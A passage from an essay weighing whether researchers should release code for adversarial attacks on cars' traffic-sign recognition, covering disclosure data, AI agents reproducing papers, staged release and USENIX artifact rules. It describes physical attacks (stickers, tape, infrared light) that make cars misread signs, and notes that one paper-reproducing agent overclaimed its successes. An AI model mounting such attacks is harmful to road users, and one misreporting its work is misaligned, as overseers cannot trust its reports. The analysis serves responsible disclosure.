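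The last part of the framework is how easily the flaw can be fixed. Software developers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with master-key locks. A 2003 publication showed how to derive the key to a whole building from the key to one room, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks.

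Sign recognition falls between these cases. A carmaker can in principle change the software without replacing hardware, but the usual fix is to retrain the model, which reduces the weakness without removing it. Attacks can transfer between models, so one pattern may affect several brands, and each company has to retrain and test its own system. Cars stay on the road for many years, and some receive new software only at a workshop, if at all.

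A sticker on a stop sign is visible and a road worker can remove it, which gives defenders an advantage over the owners of a hacked server. But removing it repairs only one sign, and somebody must first notice that the sticker is an attack and not just graffiti.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason applies only weakly to sign recognition, which is a technical system that its maker can change. The better reason for caution with signs is that fixes are slow and incomplete.

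### Reasons to expect little uplift

Most published patterns do not work on most cars. Only two of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried had any effect, and the code for computing a pattern would not by itself have improved the other 28. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar gap for commercial online image-recognition services. Earlier papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective against the real services. The study attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers had measured the attacks.

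Someone who wants to cause an accident can also simply remove or cover a stop sign, which affects every car and human driver and needs no software. Less drastic tampering may confuse cameras too. *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) studies realistic-looking stickers on signs to look for weaknesses shared by several network designs. A computed pattern is more useful than crude tampering mainly when the attacker wants to fool cars without people noticing.

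*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues more generally that real attackers beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics. An attacker chooses the easiest method that works, which is rarely computing a gradient. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues supported this with data from a company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of them looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that had been familiar for decades.

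In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a closed detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A paper that counted only queries would have left out the main resource these attacks required, which was skilled people's time.

The argument applies fairly well to signs, because taking a sign down is easier than computing a pattern. It supports releasing code less well, because attackers avoid gradients partly due to the effort of computing them, and a finished program removes much of that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues nevertheless favour releasing code. They note that only half of the papers they reviewed released theirs, and argue that open code lets later researchers find and correct honest mistakes.

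### Recorded attacks outside research

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no real incident caused by an adversarial example, on road signs or anything else. They end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects intruders in computer networks. Citing Apruzzese, it notes the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders normally have no access to such a system's gradients. The same is true of the sign-recognition model in a car.

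For road signs, then, the documented attacks are tests by researchers. This suggests that attacks outside research are not common, but the evidence is limited. The database search is about four years old, and no newer search for attacks on signs seems to exist. A successful attack might also go unrecorded. If a car fails to show a speed limit, its driver has little reason to suspect a sticker, and an investigator who finds a damaged sign after a crash may not test it on the car's camera. The record also cannot show how many people would try an attack if better tools were available.

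### Reasons to expect more

An average over many cars can understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one common car model to be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues fooled car C2 in every drive with two of their attacks, and concluded that some commercial systems can be far easier to fool than research models.

Other researchers, including the DiffSign team, have also fooled commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that printed signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to its model. The study extended the method from *Rogue Signs*, whose code and data are public, so open research can help someone build a stronger attack.

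A finished tool also lets people attempt an attack they could not have programmed themselves. The Next Web's *Understand adversarial attacks by doing one yourself with this tool* (2020) describes adversarial.js, a program that runs in a web browser. Kenny Song developed it to educate people about adversarial attacks. A visitor can select a picture of a stop sign and a false label such as "120 km/h", then click to produce an altered picture. The result is only a digital image, and in many cases it fails to fool the model even in that form. Still, the program reduces the computing stage of an attack to a few clicks.

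The Mirai malware is an example of what can happen when such a tool works reliably. In 2016 it took over internet-connected devices and used them together in attacks, and SecurityWeek reports that the release of its source code led to copycat versions. Alder's code could spread as easily as Mirai's, but the copycats could reach their victims over the internet. A sign attacker has to make an object and take it to a road, and each attack would affect only the cars that pass that sign.

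### What happened when people published software exploits

Software security has better data on whether publishing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, leads to attacks. Security companies run sensors that record attacks on known flaws. The largest relevant study is Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, published in 2021 with the security company Kenna. It covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and draws on scans of 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, and on attack records from Fortinet and other sources.

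Cyentia reports that 6.5% of flaws had public exploit code, 3.7% showed signs of exploitation, and 1.3% had both. These figures are enough to fill in the following table.

| | Exploited | No sign of exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 1.3% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| No public exploit code | 2.4% | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| Total | 3.7% | 96.3% | 100% |

Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3/6.5) and 2.6% of those without it (2.4/93.5). Exploited flaws with public code saw nearly 15 times as much activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organisations. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* adds that attackers used published code 30 times as often when it let them run their own commands on a remote machine.

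The timing results also count against early release. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for the others, although supporters of early release expect it to make defenders act faster. An earlier Kenna and Cyentia study of 473 exploited flaws from 2019 found a 47-day head start for attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

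This doesn't prove that the code caused the attacks. A flaw in widely used software attracts both researchers who write exploits and criminals who want victims. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* followed 75,807 flaws and found that some types were much more likely than others to get public code, and severe flaws slightly more likely. The 17-point difference therefore partly reflects differences between the flaws, and the true uplift is probably smaller. Sometimes a researcher may even publish code after seeing an attack.

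Dates of exploitation are also less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected open records on 3,758 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of these, the earliest date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when somebody published an exploit. That error would make exploitation seem to begin when the code appears. They corrected it, and nothing suggests that Cyentia made the same mistake, but a figure like 98 days depends on careful record-keeping.

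The share of attacks that happen without public code is more certain. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated public exploit for 36% of exploited flaws, and Cyentia's figures give 35% (1.3/3.7). Help Net Security reports no known public code for about two-thirds of observed exploitations, though it notes that many attacks need none. The earlier study of 473 flaws found public exploits for a much higher share, about 70%, so the result depends on which flaws are studied.

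Publication may also shorten the period of danger. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), summarising their research in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, say that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. They agree with Cyentia that attackers benefit at first. The later benefit to defenders depends on having a fix to install.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms mainly with Chinese firms that could not use the model. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, yet the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. In a comparison with other large firms outside China, the number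 of exploited flaws did not change. Firms with access also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Disclosing more flaws did not lead to more attacks here, but these firms were mostly disclosing flaws in their own products, which they could fix.

These results apply only partly to road signs. A software exploit that works on one machine usually works on every machine with the same version, and an attacker can try it on thousands in an hour. The 15-fold difference in activity is largely due to this automation, so stickers are unlikely to produce a similar one. Criminals can also make money from hacking a company, but there is no obvious buyer for an attack that hides a stop sign.

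Defenders, however, seem worse off with cars. Organisations in the Cyentia study fixed flaws in about two months on average, with patches that worked. A carmaker may need much longer to retrain, test and distribute a new sign detector, which would still be imperfect. The Mosk result is encouraging for a group that reports an attack to carmakers and waits for a fix, but it offers little support for releasing a program when no fix exists.

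### Whether defenders have time to rebuild attacks

Even if experts can rebuild an attack from the paper, withholding the code may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have less time to rebuild it. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a survey of 80 papers on the security of language software, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain that attackers have a strong incentive to work on one promising flaw, while defenders have to handle alerts, respond to incidents and maintain their systems. The survey cites a report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Researchers also have limited resources, so Lent and colleagues recommend that they help each other by releasing code where appropriate.

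Released attack code can save a carmaker more time than an attacker, because the carmaker needs to test against many attacks and the attacker needs only one. Suppose rebuilding a published sign attack takes one week. Releasing all the code would save one week for an attacker who picks the most promising attack, and 30 weeks for a carmaker that wants to test its system against 30 attacks.

This is a good argument for giving defenders the code, though it matters less for a large company than for a small research group. A carmaker can pay engineers to rebuild an attack or ask Alder for the program privately. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the most likely to discover the relevant knowledge themselves. University groups that test new defences have fewer people and would lose more without the code. For carmakers, the slow part may come later, when they retrain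 the detector and get it into cars.

### Agents that rebuild code from papers

AI agents are making rebuilding faster. They have become very good at running existing code, and one solved every task in the corrected CORE-Bench Hard. Writing the code from a paper's description is harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured both in *RECLAIM*, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one central result in advance and gave the agent a computing budget. A separate model then checked the agent's logs to see whether the agent had really produced the number.

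| What the authors of the paper released | Best agent's share of papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

All four agents did worst on the papers without code, where they succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts combined. Across the three groups combined, most successful runs used the original authors' main program. The gap between 41% and 15% doesn't reflect only the effect of having code, because each group contains different papers. When a paper comes with weights, the agent often only has to test a finished model, but when there is no code, it has to write the method and train it.

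The attempts cost an average of $12.21 each. The failed ones used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so more computing time would not have helped much. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents also misjudged their own work. One claimed 43 successes, but the checks confirmed only 10 of them.

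Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so 15% is probably well below what the best current models can do. Three of the four agents they tested ran on models that anyone can download. This matters for withholding code because a company can program its online model to refuse harmful requests but cannot supervise a copy on somebody else's computer.

Other results from 2026 vary with the papers tested and how success is defined. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent worked from the materials of four scientific papers. In twelve runs it matched all 158 claims it had set out to test, although some runs came closer to the original numbers than others. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports on a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another leading conference. They fully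 reproduced 266 papers (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Missing artifacts were one of the main obstacles.

These studies cover machine learning in general, and a sign attack may be easier or harder to reproduce than a typical paper's method, but the implication for marginal uplift is still fairly clear. In the example at the start of this section, someone with only the paper had a 10% chance of computing a working pattern. If an agent raises this to 60% while the chance with the code stays at 90%, the uplift from the code falls from 1.2 percentage points to 0.45, but the chance of harm from the paper alone rises from 0.15% to 0.9%. Withholding the code then prevents less harm, and the decision whether to publish the method at all matters more.

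The same change reduces the benefit of releasing code for replication, because an honest reader can also ask an agent to rebuild the attack. But agents may weaken the protection from withholding code sooner than they replace the original code for replication. RECLAIM counts an attempt as successful only if the agent gets close to the published number by a faithful method, which is what a researcher checking Alder's 80% needs. An attacker can use any pattern that works, even if the agent misunderstood the paper and wrote a different program. A researcher also still needs the original code to find out why a rebuilt attack performs differently, as the mistaken copy of stochastic activation pruning showed.

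An agent can simulate distance and light for an attacker or a researcher, but a person still has to print the pattern and test whether a car misses the sign. Hamon and Junklewitz matched GRAPHITE's published results on a computer but could not reliably produce physical patches. In the invented example, even an agent that always computed a working pattern would raise the chance of harm to only 1.5%, because printing the pattern and fooling the car would be as difficult as before. As computing a pattern gets easier, records of successful road tests will become a larger part of what an attacker can gain from a release, especially if the records identify the car.

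## Delayed, partial and restricted release

A group that has made a real car fail to recognize a stop sign can publish the method without naming the car. It can also publish the paper first and the code six months later, or share the code only with people it has vetted. Groups often combine these options.

| Option | What the group holds back, from whom and for how long | What others can still check | How it fails |
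|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the carmaker first | Everything, from the public, usually for some months | Everything, after the wait | The company doesn't answer or has no fix |
| Embargo on the code | Code and data, from everyone, until a date after the paper appears | The reasoning at once, the numbers later | The date slips, or somebody rebuilds the code first |
| Defence and evaluation code only | The attack program, from everyone, for good | The frame counts, and how the defence copes with new attacks | Mistakes in the original attack stay hidden |
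| Attack code without patterns | The printable image files, from everyone, for good | The method, with newly computed patterns | Anyone who can run the code can make a pattern |
| Patterns for named researchers | The image files, from everyone else, for good | How the same pattern does on other detectors | Newcomers get nothing, and recipients can't adapt the pattern |
| Restricted archive | All files, from anyone who fails a check, for as long as the archive runs | Nearly everything, for approved readers | Checking people takes staff, and the archive may close |
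| Access on request | All files, from everyone, until the researchers agree to send them | Whatever the researchers send | Nobody replies |
| Anonymous cars | Model and software version, from everyone but the maker, often for good | The same test on other cars | Nobody can deliberately repeat the result on the same car |

### What researchers told the companies

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a two-inch strip of black tape could make a Tesla speed up. The tape lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. Those cameras came from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers.

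The 2021 Dirty Road Patch attack targets lane centering, the software that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. According to UC Irvine, whose researchers worked on the attack, a road patch with a dirt-like pattern made the driving system OpenPilot leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time.

Newer attacks on sign recognition use infrared light, which people can't see but some car cameras detect. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, pointed an infrared laser at the sign from up to 25 metres away. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared flashlight through a printed film, using equipment that cost less than $50.

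| Attack | Whom the researchers told | What the companies answered | What the researchers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee's taped sign | Tesla and Mobileye, more than four months before publication | Both were grateful but had no plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs | A description of the tape and the tests |
| Dirty Road Patch | 13 companies that develop lane centering | Ten replied and started investigations | Test results on the project's website |
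| *Invisible Reflections* | One co-author worked at Toyota InfoTech Labs. The project's website mentions no report to a company | The website mentions none | Results and demonstration videos |
| Car tests by Wang and colleagues | The makers of all four cars | They agreed on anonymity. The paper's ethics section gives no other answer | The paper, with a promise of code and data |
| Infrared flashlight | Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi | The team tracks replies on a public web page | Source code and a dataset of infrared sign images |

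McAfee might never have published if it had agreed to wait for a fix, because neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned one for the older cars. Withholding code would not have helped either, because anyone who has read a description of the tape can repeat the attack.

Ten replies out of 13 is a good response, though opening an investigation doesn't commit a company to a repair. OpenPilot's code is public, so both the companies and an attacker could study the software that the patch had fooled. The project's website, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, also gives figures that another group could compare with its own. On a miniature road, the patch made OpenPilot output a steering angle of 22.3 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had computed in advance.

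Zimmer and colleagues sent the companies a defence along with the attack. The defence counts the separate shapes in the image of a sign, because the attack's patterns add many. With it in place, the attack succeeded in about 2% of the stationary tests but in 25% of images taken from a moving car, so installing it immediately would have reduced the problem but not solved it. The tracking page seems worth copying because it can record a company's answer that arrives a year after the paper is printed.

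### Why an embargo may have no natural end

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company is responsible for a flaw and can patch it before publication. With a sign detector, it is often unclear who should fix the flaw, what needs fixing, and when the fix is complete.

An infrared attack can affect the company that makes the image sensor, the supplier that builds the camera system and trains the model, and the carmaker that installs the system. Zimmer and colleagues therefore wrote to two sensor makers as well as to Mobileye and two carmakers. Each extra company notified makes the attack harder to keep secret. If 13 companies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking it during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%.

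The weakness usually lies in how the model responds to a large family of unusual pictures, not in a line of code that can be corrected, and a fix for one picture may not cover the next. Sato and colleagues proposed detecting laser attacks by looking for speckle, the grainy texture that laser light leaves on a rough surface. Their detector caught 96% of daytime attacks, with false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary images. But Zimmer and colleagues used a flashlight instead of a laser, and they explain that their patterns show no strong speckle.

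In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning strip of infrared lamps in front of the sign. The camera records the strip as a bright disc, and their detector looks for a magenta tint around it. The detector raised two false alarms on about 27,000 ordinary images and caught between 55% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the test. The tint is particular to the camera sensor they used, so a carmaker with a different sensor would have to work out its own version of the detector.

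An infrared filter over the lens comes closest to a patch. Kühr and colleagues tested the same sensor with and without one, and the filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. They warn that fitting filters to cars already on the road may be infeasible and that a filter can make the camera worse in low light. Some manufacturers leave it out for that reason. Kühr and colleagues also built a version of the lamp that uses visible light, which an infrared filter would let through. Its blue, cyan and magenta discs worked at every distance they tried, up to 20 metres.

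Even a good fix takes time to reach the cars. Suppose a share u of the affected cars can download a new detector, and the others stay vulnerable until their owners scrap them, on average L years later. If cars leave the road at a constant rate, the vulnerable share of the original fleet after t years is

$$v(t) = (1-u)\,e^{-t/L}$$

With u = 40% and L = 10 years, the vulnerable share takes 10 × ln 6, or about 18 years, to fall to 10%. If 95% of the cars can download the update, only 5% are vulnerable when it arrives, and the embargo can end that day. These figures are invented and rest on the generous assumption that the new detector resists the attack completely, but they show why an embargo "until it is fixed" can last three months for one company and nearly two decades for another.

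A researcher does better to agree with the company on a calendar date for release than on a condition. A date gives the company time to test its cars, prepare an update or warn drivers, and the company can ask for an extension if it shows that an update is coming. Without a date, a company that prefers silence can keep delaying release by continuing to investigate. It could also ask a court to block the paper.

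An embargo that covers only the code can delay researchers longer than attackers. Suppose Alder's paper appears in January and the code in July. An attacker who can rebuild the program from the paper in two weeks is delayed only two weeks, while a researcher who wants to know why a rebuilt version gives a different result must wait six months for the original code. Delaying code therefore makes sense mainly when rebuilding is slow. If researchers promise code without giving a date, as Wang and colleagues did, the embargo can easily become permanent.

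### Leaving out parts of the code

*Rogue Signs*, a paper by researchers at Princeton University, shares a public repository with its longer successor, DARTS (*Deceiving Autonomous Cars with Toxic Signs*). The repository contains the code for the experiments but not the datasets or some of the scripts that start each experiment with the right settings.

The instructions give no security reason for these omissions, and security would be an unlikely explanation. The repository links to the datasets and includes the program that computes robust patterns, the weights of two classifiers, and some finished adversarial signs, so the omissions barely hinder an attacker. The missing scripts inconvenience honest readers more, since they may have to guess which settings produced a particular number, although a notebook covers most of the experiments. The omissions look like ordinary tidying up, but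 a sentence explaining each one would have made the reason clear.

A group concerned about security would leave out the attack program instead. This is harder if the paper proposes a defence. The script that retrains Alder's detector would contain much of the attack, because adversarial training needs one. Alder could publish the retrained weights without the script. Readers could then test the detector with their own attacks, but they couldn't retrain it on other signs.

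The evaluation code poses a similar problem. To check the claim that the detector missed the sign in 80% of frames, readers need either the program that makes the pattern or pictures of the pattern. If Alder withholds the program, readers need the road video, which shows the pattern. A low-resolution copy of the video may be too coarse to print the pattern from, but it may then also be too coarse to reproduce the 80% result.

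This option also prevents outsiders from checking the attack, so a mistake in it can stay hidden, as in the speech-recognition defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined. That is a serious drawback for a defence paper. It matters less when a paper only presents an attack, because a video can show that the attack worked even if outsiders cannot see how.

Publishing the attack code but withholding the finished patterns protects very little. DiffSign took 27 minutes to compute a pattern, so withholding it would delay someone with the code and a suitable computer by about half an hour. This mainly stops people who can print a pattern but can't run a Python program, and an AI agent can now help them run it. Other researchers also can't test the exact print that worked, because random steps in the program may give them a slightly different one. Withholding the patterns makes more sense when the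 code stays private too.

### Cars without names

Wang and colleagues listed five car models, one of them a decoy, and described this as the minimum anonymity needed to protect the companies. They also did not say which model was C2, the only car their attacks fooled.

If a reader knew nothing else, each of the five models would have a one in five chance of being C2. The protection is weaker than that because the paper also describes which signs each car can display, and a reader can compare those descriptions with public owner's manuals. A determined attacker could also rent all five models and test them. Wang and colleagues took a little over two hours to test one car with a full set of patterns, so identifying C2 this way would take some money and a few afternoons.

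Concealing which car is C2 also harms other people. Its owners can't find out that their car is unusually easy to fool. The maker of the decoy also comes under suspicion, even though nobody tested its car. Other researchers can't check the paper's most important result without doing their own search.

A time limit would reduce these drawbacks. The agreement could let the researchers name the car once new software has reached most owners, or after two years at the latest. They could also tell an independent testing laboratory which car it was, and the laboratory could repeat the drives and publish whether it got the same result. An attacker would learn little from either arrangement while the car was still vulnerable.

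### Access for some readers

Private sharing has helped traffic-sign research. The DiffSign team could test SIB with the finished patterns that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had sent, though it couldn't adapt them. A student with no contacts in the field might not have got the patterns.

A restricted archive makes the selection less personal. It keeps the files in one place under written rules, and somebody checks that each applicant works for a real research group or a carmaker. However, the check cannot prevent an approved user from copying the files and passing them on. Running the archive also requires staff. The Android Malware Genome Project shared samples of malicious phone apps with researchers whose identity it had verified. It stopped sharing them at the end of 2015, citing limited resources and the graduation of the students who had worked on it.

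Access on request is the easiest arrangement to set up, but critics object that requests often fail. In 2022, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested this in medicine and biology by requesting the data for 1,792 papers whose published statements offered it on request. About 14% of the requests received a reply, and 6.8% resulted in data being sent.

Code may be easier to obtain in computer security. Tramèr and colleagues got the code for all thirteen defences they studied, in some cases by asking for it. It probably helped that they were well known and the papers were recent. Zimmer and colleagues write that they couldn't run a comparison with three earlier defences, including the speckle detector from *Invisible Reflections*, because the code was either unavailable to them or impossible to extend to new attacks. Their argument that the speckle detector would miss a flashlight is physically plausible,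 but they could not test it.

Requests also get harder to answer over time. The DARTS instructions list two researchers' university email addresses, which people commonly lose when they change jobs. A group that releases files on request could at least publish who qualifies, promise an answer within a month, name a second contact, and set a date when the files become public if nobody is left to answer.

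### GPT-2 and release in stages

The best-known staged release in AI is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first released a version with only 124 million parameters. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

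OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and let several universities study the larger versions under agreements. Researchers measured how credible readers found the generated text and how well software could detect it. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Nobody can take back a published file, so releasing in stages is a sensible way to handle a risk that nobody can estimate in advance. Releasing a weaker version first lets everyone learn what people do with it, and detection tools can improve before the stronger version comes out.

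It is hard to say whether OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 worked. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. They estimated that copying it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Anyone who wanted such a model could have had one three months before OpenAI released its own. The lack of misuse could also mean that the model was never very dangerous.

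Although a sign attack doesn't come in small and large versions, a group can release its parts in order of how much they would help an attacker. The paper, the counting script and the retrained weights could come first, then the attack code, and finally the print that worked on a car. Deciding when to begin each later stage is difficult. OpenAI could look for generated text on the internet, but nobody routinely inspects road signs for adversarial stickers, so Alder would learn very little from six months without a reported attack after the first stage. The later stages should depend on events that somebody can verify, such as a software update reaching the cars or another group publishing equivalent code.

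### The options for Alder's paper

So far, Alder's group has tested its pattern only on a research detector, not on a commercial car. No company has a known flaw to repair, so there is no repair to wait for before releasing the code. The code would probably give attackers little extra help, and readers need the attack program to judge the defence. Alder should publish everything with the paper and send carmakers a copy.

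Now suppose the group rents a popular car and the pattern hides the sign from it on all ten drives. The car's name and the printed pattern would then be the most dangerous things the group has. Withholding only the print would be pointless, because anyone with the attack code and settings could make a similar one. Alder should report the result to the maker, agree on a publication date perhaps four months away, and keep the whole paper private until then.

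What happens on that date depends mostly on the maker's answer.

- **An update is nearly ready.** If the maker can show that most affected cars will have new software in a fifth month, one more month is worth the wait. Alder can then publish everything, including the name of the car and the software version that failed.
- **The maker has no fix or doesn't reply.** More waiting would gain nothing. Alder can publish the paper with the car unnamed, the retrained weights, and the attack code with settings for a different sign that the car still reads correctly. The working print and its settings can go into a restricted archive for carmakers and testing laboratories.
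- **The update only helps partly.** Alder should test the updated car before naming it. If the pattern still works on three drives out of ten, the name is still useful to an attacker.

The second plan assumes that changing the sign disables the attack. If anyone can restore the stop sign by editing one line, the code belongs in the archive too. Alder would then have to tell readers that they can't fully check the defence, and a conference that requires code would have to grant an exemption.

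The number of affected companies also matters. If the same pattern fools cars from six makers, Alder should find out whether they buy their cameras from one supplier. If they do, the software model of disclosure fits fairly well, and a wait of several months is reasonable. If the six systems are separate, a leak is more likely and the slowest company could hold up the other five, so a shorter, fixed wait for everyone is better.

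If two strips of tape worked as well as the computed pattern, withholding the code would protect nobody, as in the McAfee case. Alder's only remaining choices would be when to describe the tape and whether to name the car.

Before deciding, the group can also test how much protection it would get from holding back the code by asking an AI agent to rebuild the attack from the draft paper. If the agent produces a working pattern by the evening, a six-month embargo on the code would delay a capable attacker by about a day. Alder would then have to consider leaving details out of the paper, or accept that the paper gives away the attack and release the code with it. If the agent still fails after a week, holding the code back for a few months could give the carmaker useful time, although a better agent might succeed before the embargo ends.

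## What conferences require of authors

A group that wants to hold back its attack code also needs a conference that will accept the paper without it. Of the four leading security conferences, USENIX Security has gone furthest in requiring authors to share, and its organisers have rewritten the requirement for each of the last three editions.

### The USENIX Security rules from 2025 to 2027

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced sharing by default for the 2025 conference. Authors had to publish their artifacts or justify in detail why they could not, and the call's only example of a reason was a licensing restriction. A committee looked at the artifacts after acceptance, so reviewers could recommend a paper without seeing any code.

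USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) began requiring authors to supply their artifacts with the submission, and reviewers used them in judging it. It also added an exemption that fits attack papers, allowing authors to withhold material "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) shortens the 2026 reason for withholding material to "adversarial risk", which is broader because it no longer mentions defences. Under the old wording, the reason for withholding an attack disappeared, at least in principle, once cars had a defence against it, but now it can last as long as somebody sees a risk. However, USENIX now wants reviewers to receive the withheld material if at all possible, with a note on what will stay private. In 2026, authors with a good enough reason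 could withhold it from reviewers too.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When authors share | After acceptance, before the final paper is due | With the submission | Within three days of the submission deadline |
| Examples of reasons not to publish | Licences | Licences, attacks without deployed defences, harm to study subjects | Licences, "adversarial risk", harm to study subjects |
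| Discussion of ethics | Required | Required, in its own appendix | Strongly encouraged |
| Replication papers | Welcome under a new topic | Welcome as a category of their own | Not accepted |

Released code is less useful now that USENIX Security no longer accepts replication papers. Rerunning old attacks can take months, and researchers need somewhere to publish the results. A group that tested FTE on a car with the original code would have to submit the work as something other than a replication, or send it to another conference. The NDSS Symposium, for example, welcomes survey papers with new experiments that replicate earlier work.

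### One attack paper from submission to archive

Suppose Alder's pattern hides a stop sign from a popular car. The group has told the carmaker and submits its paper to the second round of USENIX Security 2027, which closes on 26 January. The paper needs an Open Science appendix that describes the artifacts behind the main results and gives anonymous links to them. The group then has three more days to upload the files and remove anything that identifies it, such as usernames or the code's change history, after which nobody may change the files. The group also needs to check the road video in that time, since it could easily show the university's car park.

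Only the paper's assigned reviewers may open the submitted files, and they must keep them confidential. Alder can therefore show reviewers the attack code and the working print, and state in the appendix that neither will become public. A reviewer could run the attack for more steps or read the script that counts missed frames. However, the call does not require reviewers to run anything, and many are short of time.

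Reviewers also judge the reason for withholding files. Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, if reviewers disagreed with the justification, the authors had to share the artifact or have the paper dropped. An accepted justification covered only the sensitive files. Alder might have a good reason to withhold the print, but would still have to publish the counting script and the retrained weights.

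After acceptance, authors put the files in a permanent archive. USENIX recommends Zenodo and does not accept GitHub or personal websites. Authors can put sensitive files in a closed deposit and approve each request for access, while everything else stays open. A restricted archive takes little effort to set up, but the authors have to answer the requests, and people often stop answering.

A committee then compares the archive with the list in the paper and with the files the authors originally submitted. In 2026, first-round authors had only a week between the acceptance notice and the deadline for this check. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* recommend linking to the exact version of the files if the authors want no further tests, and using a link that always leads to the newest version if they do, because the code may change during testing. Readers who follow the second kind of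 link should look up which version existed when the paper came out, which nobody could establish for Sabre.

The other tests, which check whether the code works and whether it reproduces the paper's main results, are optional. Authors can ask for either or both. At least two committee members do the checking and discuss problems with the authors for about four weeks. The authors write a short guide that connects each claim in the paper to the steps for reproducing it, and they must warn the committee about any program designed to do damage.

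Authors can submit material for these tests even if they cannot publish it. This seems the most useful provision for a group like Alder's, because the attack code could earn a badge for reproduced results and still stay private. Readers would have some independent assurance that the program exists and produces the published figure. However, the committee would use Alder's own video and would probably not test the sign from a moving car.

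The timetable also suits coordinated disclosure fairly well. USENIX will publish second-round papers on 11 August 2027, 197 days after the submission deadline, which is longer than the four months that Alder and a carmaker might agree on. First-round papers appear online months earlier, but their authors can request an embargo until the same day.

If the 2027 organisers keep the 2026 order of events, the committee will check the archived files before final papers are due on 3 June, so open files could be online two months before the paper. An embargo did not excuse authors from this check in 2026. Alder should ask the committee's chairs early whether the sensitive files can stay closed until August.

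### What happens to authors who do not comply

USENIX can reject a paper that lacks artifacts without a good reason. It can also withdraw an acceptance if the archived files fail the check or arrive late, or if the authors later restrict access to files that are not sensitive. For 2025 the organisers added that USENIX could bar authors from submitting to future editions in egregious cases, such as breaking a promise to share.

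The check before publication probably matters more than the threat, because it prevents papers from being published before the promised code is released. At USENIX Security, authors who list their code as available must provide it before the paper comes out. Wang and colleagues could publish their car tests at NDSS in 2025 after only promising to release their code, and NDSS still only "strongly encourages" sharing in its 2027 call.

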